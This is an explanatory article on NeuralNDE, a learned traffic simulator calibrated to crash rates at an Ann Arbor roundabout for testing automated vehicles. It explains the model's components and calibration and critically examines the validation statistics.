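# NeuralNDE: Henry X. Liu's work on simulated traffic that matches real crash statistics

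## Why a simulator for testing automated vehicles must match real crash rates

NeuralNDE is a computer simulation of road traffic for measuring the safety of automated vehicles (AVs), which are driven by software. A group at the University of Michigan built it, trained it on recordings of real cars at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, and published it in April 2023. The simulated cars that share the road with the AV being tested are called background vehicles. They should drive as people do, which includes making mistakes and occasionally crashing. Researchers call this kind of simulated traffic a naturalistic driving environment (NDE).

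Henry X. Liu, who leads the group, is a professor of civil and environmental engineering at Michigan. He has also directed Mcity, the university's public-private research partnership, since early 2022 (Mcity, 2024). Mcity has its own test track for automated vehicles.

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) aimed to simulate traffic that matches real traffic in its distributions of speeds and distances between vehicles, and in the frequency, types and severity of crashes. They call this statistical realism, and they especially emphasize safety-critical events, meaning crashes and near-misses. They observe that most earlier simulators for automated vehicles had concentrated on the vehicle itself, with accurate physics and convincing camera images. The surrounding traffic either replayed recorded journeys or followed simple rules.

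Liu said in the University of Michigan's announcement of NeuralNDE, *World's first realistic simulated driving environment based on 'crash-prone' Michigan intersection*, that the simulation reproduces dangerous situations "so we can evaluate the safety performance of autonomous vehicles". Fortune (2024) reported in October his complaint that American vehicle safety regulation is "reactive" because the government investigates self-driving cars only after serious incidents. He wanted a regulation, or perhaps a voluntary test. Road mileage alone can hardly provide such a test. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that an automated vehicle would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that it is as safe as a human driver, and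 a change to its software may mean starting again.

### Estimating a crash rate by simulation

Testing an AV in an NDE is a form of Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces a sum too large to compute with an average over random samples. Let x stand for everything the background vehicles do during one drive, and P(x) for the probability of that course of events in real traffic. The AV's true crash rate is the sum, over every possible x, of P(x) multiplied by the chance that the AV crashes when x happens. Nobody can work through every x. The tester therefore draws n drives at random according to P, counts the m drives that end in a crash, and reports

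crash rate ≈ m / n.

The estimated crash rate m/n can be wrong for two reasons. The first is chance. When crashes are rare, the relative standard error is roughly 1/√m, so a test with 100 crashes has a standard error of about 10 per cent, and a longer test reduces it. The second is that the simulator may draw its drives from a distribution other than P. Running more drives does not reduce this error, because m/n then converges to the AV's crash rate in the simulator's traffic rather than in real traffic.

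Yan and colleagues give the example of a car entering a roundabout, which may collide with a circulating car if it fails to yield. The likelihood of a collision depends on the distance between the two cars. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a failure to yield causes a crash only when the gap is under five metres, and that real traffic produces such a gap in two out of a thousand entries. If a simulator spaces its cars more widely and produces such a gap in only one out of a thousand, then, all else being equal, the simulated crash rate is half the real one, and the AV looks twice as safe as it is. This also harms training, since an AV trained with wide gaps may not cope with tight ones.

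A simulator can also make an AV look worse than it is. In some simulators that learn by imitating recorded drivers, vehicles crash far more often than in real traffic. Yan and colleagues give SimNet as an example. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that inaccuracy in either direction misleads the developers who rely on the result.

### Measuring the match

Checking an NDE against real traffic requires a way to count near-misses and compare distributions. The group identifies near-misses using post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and a conflicting vehicle entering it. A small PET indicates a near-miss. If a car leaves a patch at 10.0 seconds and another enters it at 10.8, the PET is 0.8 seconds.

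For distributions the main measure is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes,

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √[ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² ].

If half the real cars on a road are slow and half are fast, but a simulator makes 60% slow and 40% fast, the two distributions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4). Their square roots are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.775, 0.632). The squared differences between these roots add up to about 0.0101. The square root of that sum is 0.1006, and dividing by √2 gives a Hellinger distance of about 0.07.

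A small Hellinger distance is weak evidence that a simulator reproduces rare events accurately. If one in a million real drives ends in a crash and no simulated drive does, the distance between the two distributions of outcomes (crash, no crash) is only 0.0007. A simulator could score almost perfectly and still be useless for measuring safety, so crash rates and near-misses need separate checks.

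### The 2021 highway study

Liu's group tried the idea on a simpler road, a three-lane highway, before the roundabout. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, built the highway NDE from about 8,200 hours of recorded driving from two Michigan programmes, restricted to dry daylight conditions and speeds of 20 to 40 metres per second.

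The researchers sorted the recordings into six situations: driving freely, following another car, and four kinds of lane change. Within each situation, they divided speeds and distances into small steps. For every combination, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions (31 levels of acceleration, a lane change to the left, and a lane change to the right). They used these frequencies to build a table of probabilities. At each step, the simulator looks up each background vehicle's situation in the table and draws an action at random according to those probabilities.

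With the tables alone, small errors at each step built up, and after a few simulated minutes the speeds had drifted far from the real ones. To correct this, Liu's team treated a vehicle's state as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. They calculated the chain's stationary distribution, the mix of states it settles into in the long run, and then searched for the smallest change to the tables that would make this mix match the recorded one.

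As a baseline, Liu's team used SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator with rule-based drivers, and calibrated it to Michigan data. They ran it with two standard formulas for how one car follows another, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and Wiedemann 99, and used Hellinger distance to measure how far the results were from real traffic.

| Simulated traffic | Speed | Gap to the car ahead |
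|---|---|---|
| SUMO with IDM | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| SUMO with Wiedemann 99 | 0.629 | 0.691 |
| Frequency tables, uncorrected | 0.786 | 0.237 |
| Frequency tables, corrected | 0.147 | 0.197 |

The match in speed improved largely because the correction was designed to fit the speed distribution. Lane changes are a somewhat better check because the correction did not change their tables. The simulated cars changed lanes once every 4.86 km, compared with once every 4.45 km in an earlier study of real highway driving.

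In the AV test, one AV model used IDM to follow other cars and a rule called MOBIL to change lanes. It made 5 million drives of 400 metres each, about 1.2 million miles in total, in each simulator. It had no accidents in SUMO and 276 in the data-driven NDE, or 5.5 per 100,000 drives.

Chance cannot account for the difference. Zero accidents in 5 million drives puts the rate in SUMO below about 6 in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence, and even that upper limit is about ninety times lower than the other simulator's rate. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to SUMO's design, which makes its drivers avoid accidents. Its developers wanted to study traffic flow, and crashes would interfere with that. An AV tested among drivers who never do anything dangerous will pass whether it drives well or badly.

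The figure of 5.5 in 100,000 may not be right, because the highway study compared simulated speeds, gaps and lane changes with real data, but not crash rates. Where the recordings held no example of a situation, the simulator used IDM and MOBIL for the background vehicles too. The seconds before a crash are among the rarest situations on any road, so the recordings probably had the least data on the situations that most affected the accident count. The study showed that the choice of simulated traffic can determine how an AV is judged, but it did not show that its own simulated traffic was correct.

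### Why faster testing does not help

Testing in a realistic NDE is slow because nearly all drives pass without incident. In separate work, also published in 2021, Feng and colleagues in Liu's group sped up the test by making dangerous encounters more frequent and then correcting the results for the change. At each moment, their program scores every manoeuvre open to the nearby background vehicles by multiplying the probability that a human driver would make it by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the AV. If one vehicle stands out as the greatest threat, the program makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while all the others drive as normal. In the trials, this altered fewer than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres around the AV.

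The correction, known as importance sampling, reweights each crash. If a drive x has probability q(x) in the altered traffic, a crash in that drive counts as P(x)/q(x) of a crash. Suppose real drivers cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and drivers in the altered traffic do so once in ten. A crash that follows from such a cut-in then counts as one thousandth of a crash. Over many drives, the weighted total gives the same crash rate as the unaltered traffic, provided the altered traffic can still produce every crash that the original could.

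To reach a set level of precision, one AV model needed 43.9 million ordinary drives but only 87,400 accelerated ones, a speed-up of about 500 times. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, needed 141 million ordinary drives or 23,200 accelerated ones, a speed-up of about 6,000 times. These factors are rough, since in repeated trials with different settings the first model needed between 114,000 and 185,000 accelerated drives on average, and the second between 2,270 and 9,400.

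But the weights depend on P(x), the traffic distribution the tester assumes, so the method is unbiased only relative to that distribution. Feng and colleagues confirmed that it is unbiased in this sense by comparing accelerated and ordinary tests on the same simulated highway. If the simulated traffic doesn't match real traffic, the accelerated test still gives the wrong crash rate, even though it produces a result hundreds or thousands of times faster.

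The group's own figures suggest that matching real crash rates may matter a great deal. The first AV model of Feng and colleagues, which also used IDM and MOBIL, averaged 513,000 miles between crashes, close to the 479,000 miles they quote for human drivers on American highways. The 276 accidents in the other highway study work out to one about every 4,500 miles. The two studies built their traffic differently and may also have used different AV settings, so the hundredfold gap can't be attributed with certainty to any one cause. Neither study compared the crash rate of its simulated human drivers with that of real ones, the obvious way to judge between them.

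Acceleration also has a weakness, because the program needs a stand-in model of the AV to identify dangerous manoeuvres. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Feng but not Liu, warn in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that if the real AV fails in situations where the stand-in does not, the test will seldom include those situations and may underestimate the crash rate. A better NDE would not fix this problem, which comes from the testing method.

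### What makes crash rates hard to reproduce

In the NeuralNDE paper, Yan and colleagues name three obstacles to statistical realism. One is the curse of dimensionality, which arises because many vehicles react to each other. A frequency table is feasible when a driver's choice depends on two or three quantities. Three quantities, each divided into ten steps, have a thousand combinations. Describing only the positions of twenty cars in a roundabout takes forty quantities, which have 10^40 combinations, too many for any set of recordings to cover.

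Crashes are also extremely rare, at about one per million miles for human drivers. Liu and Feng call the resulting difficulty the curse of rarity, because almost all the data one can collect contain next to no information about crashes. They first set out the idea in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), where they stressed that even a small absolute error matters when the odds are near one in a million. At the human crash rate, twenty simulated cars travelling at 30 miles an hour should collide about once in 1,700 hours. If the model updates each car ten times a second and makes an error that causes a crash in just one of every 100,000 updates, the cars will collide about seven times an hour.

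Liu and Feng state the problem mathematically. A neural network learns by averaging gradients, which indicate how to adjust its parameters, over many examples. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the examples are safety-critical, and that the ordinary ones add noise but contribute nothing to the gradient on average. If the squared gradient from an example is also independent of whether it is safety-critical, the variance of the plain average is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that sets the gradients from ordinary examples to zero. When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times greater. Liu and Feng say that they chose these conditions to keep the analysis clean, and that practice need not meet them exactly. It is also hard to say which examples count as safety-critical. Crashes alone are not enough, according to the 2022 version, because a system that is learning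 to avoid them also needs examples of near-misses.

The remaining obstacle is that small errors accumulate over a long simulation, which had already made simulations based on the uncorrected highway tables unrealistic. A car that drifts slightly out of position enters a situation that the training data hardly cover, so its next move is worse, and the cars around it react to that move. Eventually vehicles leave the road or collide for no realistic reason. Many learned simulators avoided this problem by running for only a few seconds at a time, which is too short to test an AV over a whole journey. The 2021 correction addressed it on a highway, where a driver mostly responds to the car in front. For the roundabout, the group replaced the tables with a neural network that predicts the movements of all the vehicles together, and used a separate component to control the frequency of crashes.

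## How NeuralNDE simulates drivers and decides which crashes happen

NeuralNDE simulates traffic in steps of 0.4 seconds. In each step, a neural network called the behaviour modelling network predicts where every vehicle will go next. If the predicted positions contain no collisions, the vehicles move there. If two vehicles would collide, a component called the conflict critic randomly accepts or rejects the crash, with a probability that depends on the type of crash. When the critic rejects a crash, another neural network, the safety mapping network, moves the vehicles apart and the simulation continues.

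Each run begins with two seconds of recorded traffic, picked at random. NeuralNDE then controls every vehicle. New cars arrive at random in each entry lane, at the average rate in the recordings, and disappear when they reach an exit. A run lasts one simulated hour, or 9,000 steps, unless a crash ends it early.

### Predicting where each vehicle goes

For each vehicle, the behaviour modelling network takes in the last five positions and headings, which cover two seconds. Each position is a pair of coordinates, and each heading is the cosine and sine of the angle at which the vehicle points.

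Small differences in position matter a lot when two cars are close, so the network first expands each of these numbers into nine. A value s becomes s plus the sine and cosine of πs, 2πs, 4πs and 8πs. This makes close values easier to tell apart. For example, 0.50 and 0.52 differ by only 0.02, but sin(8πs) is 0 for the first and about 0.48 for the second.

The core of the network is a Transformer, the design behind large language models. A language model splits text into units called tokens and calculates how they relate to each other. In NeuralNDE, each vehicle is a token. An operation called self-attention calculates how much weight every other vehicle should have in the prediction for a given one, so the prediction for a car waiting to enter a roundabout can depend heavily on the car about to pass in front of it. Language models also encode the order of the words, but cars on a roundabout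 have no natural order, so Yan and colleagues removed that part of the Transformer. Their network is small by current standards, with four layers, and they trained it to handle up to 32 vehicles at once.

The network receives no map, so it has to learn the shape of the roundabout from where the recorded cars drove. The simulated cars have no assigned destinations, and the exit each one takes results from its successive movements. The design can also include traffic lights. *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation (Yan, 2023), represents them as extra tokens that carry the colour of the light.

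The network forecasts the next five steps for every vehicle. It predicts the heading as a single value and the position as a normal distribution, from which the simulator draws at random. To use invented figures, if a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, the network might put its next position 3.2 metres ahead on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the simulator might draw 3.3 metres. This randomness lets the same situation unfold differently from one run to the next, as it would with different drivers. The simulator then adds the new positions to the vehicles' histories, and the network makes a new forecast for the next step.

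Yan and colleagues describe the forecast as a joint distribution over all the vehicles, but they simplify it by assuming that the random parts are uncorrelated, so each car's draw is independent of the others given the last two seconds of traffic. Two cars can therefore move towards the same spot in the same step, and neither reacts to the other's move until the next forecast, 0.4 seconds later. A single normal distribution also has only one peak, so it fits a driver who is a little faster or slower than average better than one who will either go or wait. Yan and colleagues note that several distributions could replace the single one.

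### Training on recorded traffic

The behaviour modelling network learns by imitation. The group gives it two seconds of recorded traffic and compares its forecast with what the drivers did next. In the published method, the penalty for one coordinate is

ln σ + (μ − a)² / (2σ²),

where μ is the predicted mean, σ the predicted standard deviation and a the value in the recording. A confident forecast (a small σ) that misses incurs a large penalty through the second term, while a needlessly vague one incurs a penalty through the first. Over many similar situations, the total is lowest when σ equals the root-mean-square error of the forecasts. If real drivers end up scattered by about 0.3 metres around the predicted position, the best σ is 0.3 metres.

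In practice, the group used a simpler penalty, which Yan gives as the mean absolute error over the next five steps, with a weight of 1 for position and 20 for heading. Absolute error alone does not train a network to predict how widely real drivers vary, and Yan does not explain how NeuralNDE learned its variances with this penalty.

Imitation over two seconds does not stop small errors from building up over an hour. The group therefore added a second kind of training, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The simulator runs forward for several steps on its own predictions. A separate network, the discriminator, receives trajectories from both the simulation and the recordings and learns to tell them apart. If D is its estimate of the probability that a trajectory is real, its training raises the average of

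log D(real) + log(1 − D(simulated)),

while the training of the behaviour modelling network lowers it. A car that drifts off the road is easy to recognise as simulated, so the behaviour modelling network incurs a penalty for producing it. This adversarial penalty has a weight of only 0.1, against 1 for position. The discriminator examines one vehicle's trajectory at a time, so it is better suited to catching a car that leaves the road than two cars that pass too close to each other.

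The whole training took about three days on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

### When the next step contains a crash

The simulator treats each vehicle as a rectangle 3.6 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and counts a crash when two rectangles overlap. The network forecasts five steps, but the conflict critic checks only the next one. If that step contains a crash, the critic classifies the crash as a rear-end, angle or sideswipe collision. In a typical angle crash, a car enters without yielding and collides with one already circulating. In a sideswipe, a car drifts into the lane of the car beside it.

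Each crash type has its own acceptance probability, which is the chance that the critic allows a predicted crash of that type. The critic makes a new random draw at every step in which the network predicts a crash, so a longer conflict is more likely to end in a crash. With an acceptance probability of 0.005, a conflict with predicted crashes at five steps has about a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in a crash.

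Rejected crashes go to the safety mapping network, which imitates a simple physical rule. The rule applies a repulsive force between the two vehicles, only along the direction each one points, until their rectangles no longer overlap. The effect is roughly that of braking or accelerating. The vehicles never steer to avoid a crash, although a real driver might. The group made the rectangles 0.2 metres longer and wider for this step to leave a small buffer.

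To train the safety mapping network, the group generated random arrangements of vehicles, applied the rule to them and taught the network to reproduce the corrections. Vehicles scattered evenly over the roundabout would rarely overlap, so the group placed a fifth of them close to others. Training took about 20 days, much longer than for the behaviour modelling network.

A few lines of code could apply the rule that the safety mapping network took 20 days to learn, but a network has the advantage of being differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in its input changes its output. The group could therefore place the finished safety mapping network inside the training of the behaviour modelling network and still calculate how to adjust the latter. This also meant that the behaviour modelling network didn't have to learn to avoid every collision, which it could hardly have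 done from recordings with so few dangerous moments.

The correction uses only the vehicles' current positions and headings, not their speeds, so it can't ensure that the braking it implies is physically possible. It also leaves the two vehicles very close together, so most rejected crashes presumably become near-misses. If so, the simulator's near-misses come partly from the repulsion rule and partly from learned driving.

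### Calibrating the acceptance probabilities

The group sets the acceptance probabilities in two stages, first to match the overall rate of real crashes at the roundabout and then to match the mix of crash types.

In the first stage all types share one acceptance probability, p. The group starts from a random guess, runs the simulation, measures the crash rate and updates p:

new p = old p × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate).

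If p is 0.02 and crashes happen four times as often in the simulation as in real traffic, the new value is 0.005. The group then reruns the simulation with the new value and repeats the process until the two crash rates are close enough. Each simulation must be long enough to contain many crashes.

A uniform acceptance probability thins out all types of crash equally, so it leaves their proportions as the behaviour modelling network produced them. The second stage corrects the proportions. Let s(j) be type j's share of the simulated crashes after the first stage, and r(j) its share of the real ones. The new acceptance probabilities p(j) have to satisfy two conditions. The overall chance of acceptance must stay the same, so that the crash rate does not change:

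Σ s(j) · p(j) = p.

And each type must make up its real share of the accepted crashes:

s(j) · p(j) / Σ s(j) · p(j) = r(j).

By the first condition, the sum in the second one equals p, which gives

p(j) = p × r(j) / s(j).

In the following example all the figures are invented, and p is 0.005.

| Crash type | Simulated share | Real share | Acceptance probability | Simulated share × acceptance probability |
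|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 50% | 20% | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Angle | 30% | 50% | 0.0083 | 0.0025 |
| Sideswipe | 20% | 30% | 0.0075 | 0.0015 |

The last column adds up to 0.005, so the crash rate is unchanged, and its entries are in the proportions 20, 50 and 30, as in the real crashes.

Calibration can only reweight the crashes that the behaviour modelling network produces. If the network never produces a type of crash, s(j) is zero, the formula has no solution, and that type will be missing from the simulation however often it happens on the road. A type that the network produces very rarely can also be a problem, because an acceptance probability cannot exceed 1. With p at 0.005 and a real share of 20 per cent, the type has to make up at least one in a thousand of the simulated crashes. The network must also produce too many crashes to begin with, because calibration cannot raise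 the crash rate above what it would be with every predicted crash accepted.

The calibration also doesn't change anything within a crash type. Two rear-end crashes have the same chance of acceptance even if one is a light bump and the other a fast impact, or if they happen at different entrances. The method Yan and colleagues present allows the acceptance probability to depend on the details of the predicted trajectories, but the version they built uses only the crash type. The simulator therefore predicts the severity of crashes, while their rate and type are calibrated. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a later simulator that starts from human errors instead, and its designers calibrate how often drivers make them.

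### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributes, the group ran an ablation study, removing or replacing one part at a time and running each variant for about 10,000 simulated hours. Two variants replaced only the Transformer, each with an older kind of network. One used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without self-attention, and the other used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes its input as a sequence.

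The table gives the Hellinger distances Yan reports between simulated and real traffic. Yielding distance is the distance between a car giving way at an entrance and the nearest circulating car in its path, and yielding speed is the speed of that circulating car.

| Variant | Speed | Distance between vehicles | Yielding distance | Yielding speed | Crash types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NeuralNDE | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
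| Without conflict critic | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.580 |
| Without adversarial training | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Without safety mapping network | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.333 |
| LSTM in place of Transformer | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| MLP in place of Transformer | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.194 | 0.073 | 0.130 |

The Transformer clearly matters for ordinary driving. With the MLP, the mismatch in yielding distance was about five times as large as with the full model, and the mismatch in yielding speed was about twice as large. With the LSTM, both were more than twice as large as with the full model. The crash figures for these two variants are harder to interpret because Yan does not say whether the group recalibrated the acceptance probabilities for each one, and probabilities that suit one network's mistakes may not suit another's.

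The case for adversarial training is weaker. Without it, the match was slightly better for speed and yielding distance and slightly worse for yielding speed. Yan reports that the crash rate and the mix of crash types got worse, but the change in the mix, a rise in Hellinger distance from 0.019 to 0.041, may be chance. If the simulated traffic was about as heavy as the real traffic, 10,000 hours contained roughly 160 crashes. Even a simulator with exactly the right proportions would have an average squared Hellinger distance of about (k − 1)/(8n) for n crashes of k types, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.04 for 160 crashes of three types.

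Chance cannot explain the 0.580 for the variant without the conflict critic. Without the critic, the group could not control how often crashes happened or what type they were, and neither matched reality. Crashes still occurred, presumably because the safety mapping network, which only approximates the repulsion rule, failed to prevent some of them. If so, the full model also has a few such crashes, which bypass the acceptance probabilities. This would be another reason to calibrate by repeated simulation instead of calculating p once.

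Removing the safety mapping network had the largest effect. The conflict critic cannot work without it, because nothing else corrects the crashes the critic rejects. Every predicted crash therefore happened, and the crash rate was several orders of magnitude too high. This variant still matched real traffic in speed, distance and yielding as well as the full model did, or marginally better.

The behaviour modelling network thus learned ordinary driving from the recordings, but the crash frequency comes from the calibration. The full model's crash rate is within about 3 per cent of the real one, which shows that the calibration reached its target but is little evidence of how well the network represents dangerous driving. Better evidence has to come from quantities that the group did not calibrate, such as crash severity and the pattern of near-misses.

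## The Ann Arbor roundabout: the data, the results and what they show

The roundabout at State Street and Ellsworth Road, on the south side of Ann Arbor, has two lanes and heavy traffic. Xintao Yan, the paper's first author, and colleagues cite a ranking that gives it the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Yan said in the University of Michigan's announcement that the group chose a roundabout because drivers there must "spontaneously negotiate and cooperate", which makes it difficult for an AV.

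Sensors on light poles record the traffic continuously. Software detects each vehicle and tracks its position and heading every 0.4 seconds, which is also the simulator's time step. A car travelling at 8 metres per second moves 3.2 metres between readings, so the recordings capture a driver's choice of gap better than a sudden brake or swerve.

### Three sets of data

The group used three sets of data from the roundabout, which Yan describes in his dissertation. They cover different periods and served different purposes.

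| Data | Period | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle trajectories | Sunday 2 May 2021, 10:00 to 17:00 | About 17,000 road users | Training |
| Crashes and distance driven | About 75 days from August to mid-November 2021, 7:00 to 19:00 | 14 crashes in 116,000 km | Real crash rate |
| Police crash reports | 2016 to 2020 | 520 crashes | Real crash types and severity |

Before training, the group removed every frame that contained a pedestrian, a cyclist or a trailer, because there were too few of them to learn from. The simulated traffic therefore has none, and an AV tested in it never has to stop for someone crossing the road. Yan notes that the method could include other road users if there were enough data.

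The training data probably contained no crashes. Fourteen crashes in 75 twelve-hour days is one every 64 hours, so seven hours of training data would contain about 0.1 crashes on average.

The three periods also differ in their traffic. The trajectories come from the middle of one Sunday in May. The crash rate comes from an autumn that included weekday rush hours, and the police reports cover five years, including nights, winters and the pandemic in 2020. Calibration can hide this mismatch. If weekday drivers crash more often than Sunday drivers, raising the acceptance probability makes the simulation match the weekday crash rate, but the simulated cars still drive as people did that Sunday.

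The real crash rate was 1.21 per 10,000 km, or one crash about every 5,100 miles driven inside the roundabout. That is roughly 200 times the average of one per million miles that Yan and colleagues cite for human drivers. At that average rate, 116,000 km of traffic would have produced about 0.07 crashes, too few to calibrate a simulation.

### Ordinary driving

The group compared 100 hours of simulated traffic with real traffic on four measures of ordinary driving: the speed of circulating vehicles, the distance between vehicles, yielding distance and yielding speed. To measure the distance between two vehicles, the group covered each one with three circles and measured between the nearest centres. For the two yielding measures, a car counted as giving way if it slowed to below 5 mph in the area just before an entrance, and the group considered only circulating cars in the conflicting quarter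 of the roundabout.

The table shows the Hellinger distances from real traffic that Yan reports for NeuralNDE and for SUMO.

| Measure | NeuralNDE | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.040 | 0.189 |
| Distance between vehicles | 0.031 | 0.172 |
| Yielding distance | 0.037 | 0.148 |
| Yielding speed | 0.033 | 0.171 |

NeuralNDE was four to six times closer to real traffic than SUMO on every measure. But the comparison favoured NeuralNDE, which had learned from thousands of drivers at this roundabout. The group tried several settings for SUMO's car-following rule and reported the best, and it left the lane-changing rule at its defaults. Every SUMO driver had the same desired speed of 12.5 metres per second.

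However, local data do not explain the whole advantage. The variant with a plain network in place of the Transformer had the same training data, but its yielding distances were further from reality than SUMO's (0.194 against 0.148).

The simulated cars also left by each exit in realistic proportions. For example, few real drivers who enter from the west take the first exit, and few simulated ones did. These proportions are a prediction, since nobody assigns the simulated cars a destination. The amount of traffic matched too, but that was expected because the group had set the arrival rates from the recordings.

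The yielding measures matter for safety because many of the roundabout's crashes happen at the entrances. But they cover only drivers who slowed almost to a stop. They leave out drivers who enter at 15 mph in front of a circulating car, which is the behaviour that causes angle crashes. Measuring the smallest gaps that drivers accepted would have been a more direct test.

The group apparently made these comparisons with the same traffic it had used for training. Yan describes only one set of trajectories from Ann Arbor, the seven hours in May, and does not mention that the group held any of it back for testing. *Modeling Naturalistic Driving Environment with High-Resolution Trajectory Data* (Feng, Yan and Liu, 2023), the final report to the research centre that funded the project, likewise lists only crash data under validation.

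The match still shows that small errors didn't build up over the hour-long runs the way they did with the uncorrected highway tables. If they had, the speeds and distances would have drifted away from those in the training data. The match can't show whether the simulator would also match the roundabout on another day. The group could probably have checked this, since it had observed 75 days of traffic that autumn.

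### The crash rate

The group used about 15,000 hours of simulation to calculate crash statistics. Each hour of simulated traffic took about 24 minutes to compute on the university's cluster. The simulated cars crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 times in real traffic.

Yan and colleagues present this as evidence that NeuralNDE reproduces the real crash rate. But they had calibrated the conflict critic to that same rate, so even a badly designed simulator could have matched it.

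The real rate is also uncertain, because it rests on 14 crashes. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. The 95 per cent interval for the expected number then runs from 7.65, at which 14 or more crashes would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, to 23.5, at which 14 or fewer would. Dividing by 11.6, the distance driven in units of 10,000 km, gives

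0.66 to 2.0 crashes per 10,000 km.

At the low end of this range, NeuralNDE's drivers would crash nearly twice as often as real ones, and at the high end almost 40 per cent less often. The group would have seen the same close match in either case.

Even the simulated rate is uncertain by more than the 3 per cent gap between the two rates. If the simulated traffic was as heavy as the real traffic that autumn, 15,000 hours contained about 240 crashes, which gives a standard error of 6 or 7 per cent. More computing time would reduce this error, but the error in the real rate is much harder to reduce. Measuring the real rate to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 385 crashes, or five to six years of recording at the pace of autumn 2021. Measuring it to within 3 per cent would take more than 60 years.

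The police reports contain 104 crashes a year, or about 21 in 75 days, which is roughly consistent with 14 crashes in the daytime hours of 75 days. The group could have calculated a much more precise crash rate from the 520 crashes in the police reports if it had also known how far people drove through the roundabout in the five years they cover.

### Crash types

The small Hellinger distance between the simulated and real mix of crash types, 0.019, likewise reflects the calibration, which used the same police reports.

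The simulator classifies crashes by the cars' relative positions and headings. A crash is a rear-end collision if one car is in front of the other and their headings differ by less than 40 degrees. It is a sideswipe if the cars are side by side and within 30 degrees of parallel, whether they face the same way or opposite ways. It is head-on if the collision is frontal and the headings differ by more than 90 degrees. All other crashes are angle crashes.

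The calibration fitted the frequencies of only those crash types that made up more than 5 per cent of the police-reported crashes: rear-end, angle and sideswipe. The simulator counts a crash only when two vehicles overlap, so a car that runs off the road by itself is not counted.

### Severity

The group did not calibrate crash severity, so it is a better test of the learned driving. The police reports give the worst injury to anyone involved in each crash. Of the 520 crashes, 498 caused no injury, 22 caused minor injuries and none caused serious or fatal injuries.

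Simulated crashes produce no injury data, so the group estimated injuries from the change in each vehicle's velocity during the impact, known as Delta-V. It assumed that the two cars have equal mass and stick together. Under these assumptions, if a car travelling at 30 mph hits a stationary one from behind, both move off at 15 mph, and the Delta-V is 15 mph for each. The group then applied thresholds from earlier research on injuries.

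| Estimated injury | Delta-V in a side impact | Delta-V in a frontal impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 8 mph | Up to 11 mph |
| Minor | 8 to 14 mph | 11 to 23 mph |
| Serious | 14 to 24 mph | 23 to 34 mph |
| Fatal | Over 24 mph | Over 34 mph |

The rear-end crash in the example would count as a minor injury, but in reality the same impact can hurt one person and leave another unharmed. The comparison therefore tests the injury thresholds along with the simulated driving, and errors in the two could cancel out.

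The Hellinger distance for severity was 0.082. A simulator in which no crash hurt anyone would score only 0.146, because 96 per cent of the real crashes caused no injury. NeuralNDE did better than that, but its injury rate could still be well off. Minor injuries occurred in 4.2 per cent of the real crashes, and a simulator would score about 0.08 if its figure were either 10 per cent or just under 1 per cent. With 240 simulated and 520 real crashes, chance alone would typically give about 0.03, so part of the mismatch is probably real.

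None of the 520 crashes caused serious or fatal injuries, so the true share of crashes that do could be anything from zero to about 0.6 per cent, or one in 175. A simulator could produce such crashes several times too often or never, and comparing it with the police reports from this roundabout would not reveal the error. Such crashes matter most in judging an AV, but cars in a busy roundabout rarely go fast enough to cause them.

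### Near-misses

Near-misses happen far more often than crashes, so they provide much more data for a test. The group compared simulated and real traffic on two measures, again using 100 hours of simulation. The Hellinger distance was 0.047 for the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart and 0.070 for PET. To measure PET, the group divided the circle into squares of 1.3 by 1.3 metres and treated each as a possible conflict point.

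The group did not calibrate the simulator to either statistic. The good match is therefore better evidence than the crash rate is that the simulator's close encounters are realistic, although the safety mapping network probably produces some of them.

The group's definition of a near-miss is very broad, however. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes or waiting in a queue are well under 10 metres apart, and most of the distances in the first comparison probably come from such harmless situations. The PET comparison extends to 4 seconds, so it also includes many encounters that no driver would find alarming.

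The most dangerous encounters therefore have little influence on the result. Suppose that one in a thousand of the real PETs is below half a second, and that the simulator produces none but gets everything else right. The Hellinger distance would be only 0.022, well below the 0.070 that NeuralNDE scored. To test how well the simulator reproduces these encounters, the group would have to compare how often PETs below half a second or one second occur per kilometre. Readings every 0.4 seconds are coarse for that purpose, since a PET of half a second is little longer than the gap between two readings.

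### A simulated crash and a real one

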